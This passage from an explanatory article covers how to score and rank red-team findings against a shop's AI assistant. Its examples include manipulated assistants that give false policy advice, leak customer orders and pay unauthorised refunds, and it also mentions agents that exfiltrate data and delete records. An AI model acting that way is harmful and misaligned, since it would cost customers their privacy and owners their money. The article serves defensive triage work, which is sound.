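F4 would probably be Critical as an extraction of personal information, and F5 would be Critical as tool misuse. F2 might be High, though no category quite describes false advice about a shop's policy. The rule is least useful for F1 and F3, because neither tester asked a model to comply with anything.

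The category determines the maximum severity before anyone considers the consequences. An assistant that pays an unauthorised £1 refund can get the same rating as one that empties the account. A fully disclosed system prompt is rated Critical even if it contains only instructions to be polite. Microsoft, by contrast, considers such disclosures out of scope, and Anthropic publishes its own system prompts. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that an automated scorer can't capture every contextual factor. Their platform lets people reclassify findings and records the changes.

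The automatic rating is still useful. In a case study on Meta's Llama Scout, the platform reported a success rate of about 85 per cent without any human-written code. A tester with hundreds of such results can use provisional ratings to decide which to read first, as long as no rating is copied into the final report before someone has read the finding.

### Where the success rate goes

None of these systems has a field for an attack's success rate. F2 worked in seven of 50 chats, and a repair that cut that rate from 14 per cent to 2 would leave its CVSS base score unchanged. Microsoft considers ease of exploitation when it chooses a label but publishes no thresholds for it. Anthropic lowers its rating for capability gain if a jailbreak produces many outputs and an expert has to pick out the ones that work. This reduces the rating for attacks that produce useless answers, but not for an attack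 that a novice can repeat until it succeeds.

OWASP argues that unpredictable agents require a shift from exploitability to probability, but its AIVSS formula uses unpredictability only to increase the score. Suppose a change makes an assistant's widely varying behaviour completely consistent, so that an attack that used to work occasionally now works every time. The assistant's non-determinism rating falls from 1 to 0. If the CVSS score is 5 and nothing else changes, the AIVSS score falls by about half a point.

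The rule described by Dheekonda and colleagues scores an attack by how completely the target complied, so an attack can receive the top score after one full success. The rule doesn't distinguish an attack that worked once in 392 attempts from one that worked 392 times.

It is better to print the success rate beside the severity score, and say how often the attacker can try, than to multiply the score by the rate. Multiplying would lower F2's CVSS score from 5.3 to 0.7 and make the finding look nearly harmless, although a customer can keep sending the message until it works. F2's entry might instead read, "CVSS 3.1 base score 5.3, assuming low attack complexity and a low loss of integrity; succeeded in 7 of 50 chats; no limit on attempts."

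## Ranking findings from different classes

Even with a severity score and a success rate for each of its five findings, the shop may still not know which to repair first. The leaked order in F4 scored higher under CVSS than the false returns advice in F2, but CVSS has no good way to represent the unauthorised refund in F5, so the shop needs another way to compare the findings.

### Whether a leak, a false answer and a refund can share a scale

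Money is the obvious common unit for ranking these findings, and Google's bounty programme for AI products puts prices on some of the losses. Its most serious category covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek reports that such an attack on a flagship product can earn $20,000, while one that steals sensitive data can earn $15,000. For Google's standard products, either attack can earn at most $15,000.

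The prices Google will pay for reports needn't match the harm to the victim. A customer hiding from a violent former partner would lose far more from a leaked address than the shop would lose from a £40 refund. Another customer's address may already be in a public directory, so no single way of weighing leaked addresses against refunds would be right for both customers.

The shop's managers can rank its findings by comparing them in pairs and deciding which of the two they would rather leave open for another month. They may still disagree, but they don't have to agree on how many refunds equal one leak.

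Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest three rough levels of severity. A low-severity failure is wrong but harmless, a medium one misleads somebody but is reversible, and a high one causes something like an unauthorised action, a regulatory violation or material harm. On these descriptions F2 is probably medium, while F4 and F5 are high, so the shop can't use the levels to decide which of those two to repair first.

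### Eight factors

For finer distinctions, Allahbakhsh and colleagues list eight factors that a severity model should consider. *Adversary capability* is the access and skill that the attack requires. *Exposure* is how easily an attacker can reach the attack's starting point, and *reliability* is how often the attack works. *Authority* covers what the AI component can do directly, what it can recommend to the people who rely on it, and what it can hide from them. *Reversibility* is whether the owner can undo the result. *Human oversight* is whether a person can stop the failure before it does harm, *consequence* is the harm itself, and *compensating controls* are other protections that limit the harm.

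The paper describes severity scoring as unresolved and gives the factors no weights. Adding up points for each factor would work poorly, because a harmless failure that anyone can cause every time might outrank a rare disaster. The factors also overlap. If a shop requires a supervisor to approve each refund, that approval is human oversight, a compensating control and a reason to expect smaller losses, but the shop should count it only once.

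Exposure and reliability affect both how likely an attack is and how bad it would be. Ranking findings by all eight factors therefore gives a repair order for one organisation, and another organisation with the same software could reasonably reach a different one.

### Ranking F1 to F5

The ranking below assumes that an average order costs £40, the refund tool has no daily limit, and customers can open as many chats as they like. It also assumes that the open administration page controls a live assistant that can read orders and pay refunds, and that staff check the returns policy before they pay a late refund. The false promise in F2 therefore costs nothing unless a staff member accepts it.

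| Factor | F1: open administration page | F2: false returns advice | F3: altered help article | F4: leaked order | F5: unauthorised refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary capability | A browser | A browser | A warehouse account and some technical skill | None, as honest customers can trigger it | A customer account and a genuine order |
| Exposure | The internet | Public chat | The staff site | Customer chat | Customer chat |
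| Reliability | Every attempt | 7 of 50 chats | Every attempt | 12 of 20 chats | 6 of 40 chats |
| Authority | Refunds, tickets and any tool a stranger adds | Advice only | Advice to every customer | Access to all orders | Payment of refunds |
| Reversibility | Settings yes, later losses perhaps not | Mostly | Article yes, advice already given perhaps not | No | Partly |
| Human oversight | None | Staff decide on late refunds | None | None | None |
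| Consequence | A stranger can reconfigure the live assistant | A dispute with a customer | False help for anyone who asks | A customer loses privacy | About £40 per order |
| Compensating controls | None | The written policy | Edit history | None | None |
| **Rank** | **1** | **5** | **4** | **2** | **3** |

F1 comes first because a stranger can change what the assistant does for everyone, and the attack works every time. The tester demonstrated only small, reversible changes to the tools, so this rank depends partly on what an intruder could plausibly do next. A manager who counted only demonstrated harm could put F4 first, because that leak needs no attacker and some customers may already be reading other people's orders.

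F4 ranks above F5 because the shop can absorb the cost of a refund but can't take back a disclosed address. A shop close to bankruptcy might reverse the order. F5's 15 per cent success rate doesn't lower its rank, because a customer can keep trying in new chats.

F3 could do more damage than F5, since a false article might send every customer to a fraudster's phone number. F3 ranks lower because only someone with a warehouse account can exploit it. F2 comes last because a member of staff must still approve any payment based on the false promise.

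Allahbakhsh and colleagues want a severity model to distinguish an unauthorised action from the manipulation of a person's decision. That distinction separates F5 from F2, but manipulation can be the more serious problem. If the security-operations assistant persuades an analyst to ignore a real intrusion, the result could be far worse than losing a few kettles, even at F2's success rate. They also write that a frequent failure can be less severe if later controls reliably stop it, and that a rare one may still be unacceptable if the system has a lot of authority.

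### Changing one fact at a time

The order depends on facts that the five class names don't include. Each row below changes only one of the original assumptions.

| Change | New order, most urgent first | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code limits refunds to £200 a day | F1, F4, F3, F5, F2 | F5 falls below F3 |
| A supervisor checks the original records and approves each refund | F1, F4, F3, F2, F5 | F5 falls to last |
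| Only the staff network can reach the administration page | F4, F5, F1, F3, F2 | F1 falls to third |

Suppose 100 customers share the message that works in F5, and each uses it to request a £40 refund on the same afternoon. The daily limit reduces the shop's loss from £4,000 to £200. However, losing £200 every day would come to £73,000 in a year, so the lower rank assumes that somebody notices and acts when refunds keep reaching the limit.

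With a supervisor in place, the assistant can request a refund but can't pay one. F5 then becomes a susceptibility that the approval step contains. If the supervisor sees only the assistant's summary, the shop should rank F5 about level with F2. The shop should also check whether an intruder could remove the approval step through the page in F1. If so, the shop can't safely lower F5's ranking until it has closed that page.

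Once the page is off the internet, F1 needs much the same access as F3, but it still ranks higher because changing the assistant's tools gives an attacker more power than changing its articles. The last row also applies in reverse. If someone accidentally exposed the internal page to the public, F1 would rise from third to first without any change to the page itself.

### Whether control-plane findings always come first

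There is a strong case for always ranking control-plane findings first. An intruder who controls the infrastructure can cause the losses in all the other classes, and may be able to undo repairs to the other findings. Control-plane attacks also tend to work every time, whereas injected instructions often fail. Even Allahbakhsh and colleagues expect resource compromise to remain the most important route in many systems.

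An isolated test server is an exception. Suppose its administration page has no login, but the server has no route to or from the internet, holds only fake orders and uses a payment service that moves no money. A stranger can't reach it, and an employee who took control could do little more than disrupt a test. The shop should fix F2 before this page, even though F2 ranks last among the findings on the live system.

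The word "test" in the server's name is not enough evidence that the server is isolated. It may share a password with the live system, or the shop may copy its settings to the live system every Friday. In either case, an intruder could use the test server to affect real customers, so the finding should move back up the ranking.

A high-impact action by an agent is another exception. An agent cutting off a city's water supply, an example from OWASP, is much more urgent than an open administration page for a billing chatbot that has no connection to the water system. If the open page controls the water agent, the argument for putting the control plane first applies again, because a stranger could cause the same shutdown at will.

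The other classes can also lead to control-plane compromise. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) grades exposed data on four levels: none, common application data, sensitive personal or business data, and secrets such as passwords and payment data. F4 exposed personal data, so it is on the third level. If the same search had returned an administrator's password, F4 would be on the top level, and a stranger could use the password to take over the control plane. The scheme raises the rating if a credential appears anywhere in the evidence, because an empty form field could otherwise lower a serious leak's rating to Low.

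A narrower rule is easier to defend. A control-plane finding should come before other findings on the same system if an attacker can realistically reach the interface and use it to cause those losses. The shop may also have good reason to fix a finding first if it is quick to repair. Adding a login to a page might take an afternoon, while redesigning the order search takes weeks. The repair plan should reflect that difference, but a quick repair should not raise the finding's severity.

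### How much context changes a rating

A study of ordinary cloud systems, not AI systems, suggests that such exceptions are common. In *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, Goldberg and Engelberg (2026) examined 9,967 findings that two commercial security platforms had rated High in the live environments of eight organisations. An AI agent looked at each affected cloud resource's settings and connections, along with data from other security products, then decided whether the rating suited that environment.

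The agent lowered 58.5 per cent of the ratings and raised 16.6 per cent, changing 75.1 per cent in total. In a wider set of 99,073 findings, each of 599 of the platforms' own rules always gave the same severity, regardless of where the problem occurred.

In one case, a platform flagged a service that contained a vulnerable software package. The agent found that no copy of the service was running and that nothing would start one automatically, so it lowered the rating to Medium. It stopped at Medium because someone could start the service again. The agent raised another finding from the same rule to Critical in a case where the package was in active use.

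Among the 4,772 changed ratings that the researchers analysed most closely, the most common reason for the change was that the resource was attached to nothing (32.3 per cent). In another 25.4 per cent, the internet couldn't reach the resource. The same kinds of facts lower the rating of the isolated test server. Where the researchers recovered investigation records, about half of the changed ratings depended on evidence from outside the flagged resource, so a tester who looked only at the server might miss the reason to change its rating.

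The agent's rules deliberately made it easier to lower a rating than to raise one. It could lower a rating after observing one protection, but to raise one it needed evidence of greater danger and had to check for anything that might block the attack. These rules may explain some of the excess of downgrades. However, the agent couldn't treat an empty search result as proof of safety, because nobody might have collected the data. A tester should apply the same standard before calling a server isolated.

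Goldberg and Engelberg work for Sola Security, the company behind the study. They checked many of the agent's deciding facts against the live cloud accounts, and 99.4 per cent of those they could settle were correct. The figure falls to 81.8 per cent if every unchecked fact in that group counts as wrong. But a correct fact doesn't prove the new rating is right. The study had no data on later attacks, so it can't show whether the findings the agent upgraded were more dangerous than those it downgraded.

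Fixed ratings for AI findings carry a similar risk. The platform that Dheekonda and colleagues describe never rates resource exhaustion above High, whether the attack slows a shop's chatbot or disables a hospital's assistant.

### Rating a chain of minor findings

Some findings become serious only in combination. Suppose the assistant tells anyone whether an email address belongs to a customer and when the next delivery to a postcode is due. Suppose also that telephone staff accept an email address and a delivery date as proof of identity. Each weakness might be rated Low alone, but a stranger who knows a neighbour's email address and postcode can use all three to redirect her parcel.

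The tester should rate this chain by the loss at its end, which is a stolen parcel. Using the highest rating among the individual steps would rate the chain only Low. The attacker needs enough access and skill for the hardest step, and a control that reliably blocks any one step stops the whole chain.

Suppose the attacker gets the delivery date in 80 per cent of chats and staff accept the caller half the time. If those steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each, the chain works 40 per cent of the time. But the caller may ring again, or a suspicious employee may warn the others. Testing the complete chain repeatedly, with the shop's permission, is therefore better than multiplying rates from separate tests.

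*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) offers a more formal rule for AI agents, grading their actions from L0 to L6 and normally giving a run the grade of its worst action. For example, deleting a file that nobody can restore is L3, and sending an attacker's text to an outside address is L4. If an agent sends private content outside and then deletes the record of the message, the run is graded L6 because the steps become increasingly serious. In the paper's experiments, one defence had an attack success rate of zero but still let through an action that affected someone outside the user's own account or files.

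This rule would catch many dangerous sequences, but it grades only what an agent does. In the parcel example, an employee takes the last step, so the shop would still have to judge the final loss itself.

Only the entry for the whole chain gets the higher rating, and its three links stay at Low. The tester needs to first demonstrate the complete chain, because almost any small leak could help someone do something worse. Once the shop has blocked one link, it can lower the chain's rating, but an attacker may find a replacement for that link.

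A finding rated minor may soon need a higher rating. Jay Gazlay, who works on vulnerability management at CISA, said his team had used an advanced AI model to turn a relatively minor denial-of-service flaw into remote code execution, according to MeriTalk. But he argued that most vulnerabilities can safely wait, and urged agencies to concentrate on internet-facing systems and flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. For the shop, that means reassessing a minor finding when new evidence appears, without assuming that every minor flaw will become serious.

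### Cobalt's figures on AI findings

Published figures suggest that testers rate AI findings as high risk more often than findings in general. Cobalt, a penetration-testing company, rated 32 per cent of the findings from its AI and language-model tests as high risk, against 12 per cent across all its tests, according to Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026). Cyentia analysed data from more than 16,500 Cobalt tests over five years. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) gives 12 per cent as the rate for every *other* type of test, so it is not entirely clear whether that figure includes AI tests.

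Cobalt has a commercial interest in these figures because they encourage companies to buy AI tests. Its sample contains only its own customers, who may differ from companies that use another firm or never pay for a test. The percentages measure the share of findings rated high, not the number of serious flaws in a typical system. If testers reported fewer minor problems in AI systems, the share of serious ones would rise even if the systems were no more dangerous.

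An "AI finding" in this data needn't involve the model's behaviour. In Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), the most common finding from AI tests in 2024 was SQL injection, an old database attack, at 19.4 per cent. The 32 per cent therefore combines ordinary software flaws with failures such as F2, and is no reason for the shop to move F2 above F1.

Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) puts 37.5 per cent of excessive-agency findings in the high-severity group, compared with 34.4 per cent for prompt injection and 28 per cent for sensitive information disclosure. These figures are weak evidence for ranking agency compromises above confidentiality compromises, because they may rest on few findings. The published percentages would fit a total of about 400 findings, which would mean six high-severity findings out of 16 for excessive agency and seven out of 25 for disclosure.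 A difference that small could easily be chance. The 50 per cent that Cobalt gives for insecure plugins and model theft might be one finding out of two.

Cobalt's customers had fixed only 38 per cent of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest rate for any type of test. In *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes this largely to faults in the models themselves, which customers often can't repair. Customers can still reduce the danger of such a fault by limiting what the model can reach.
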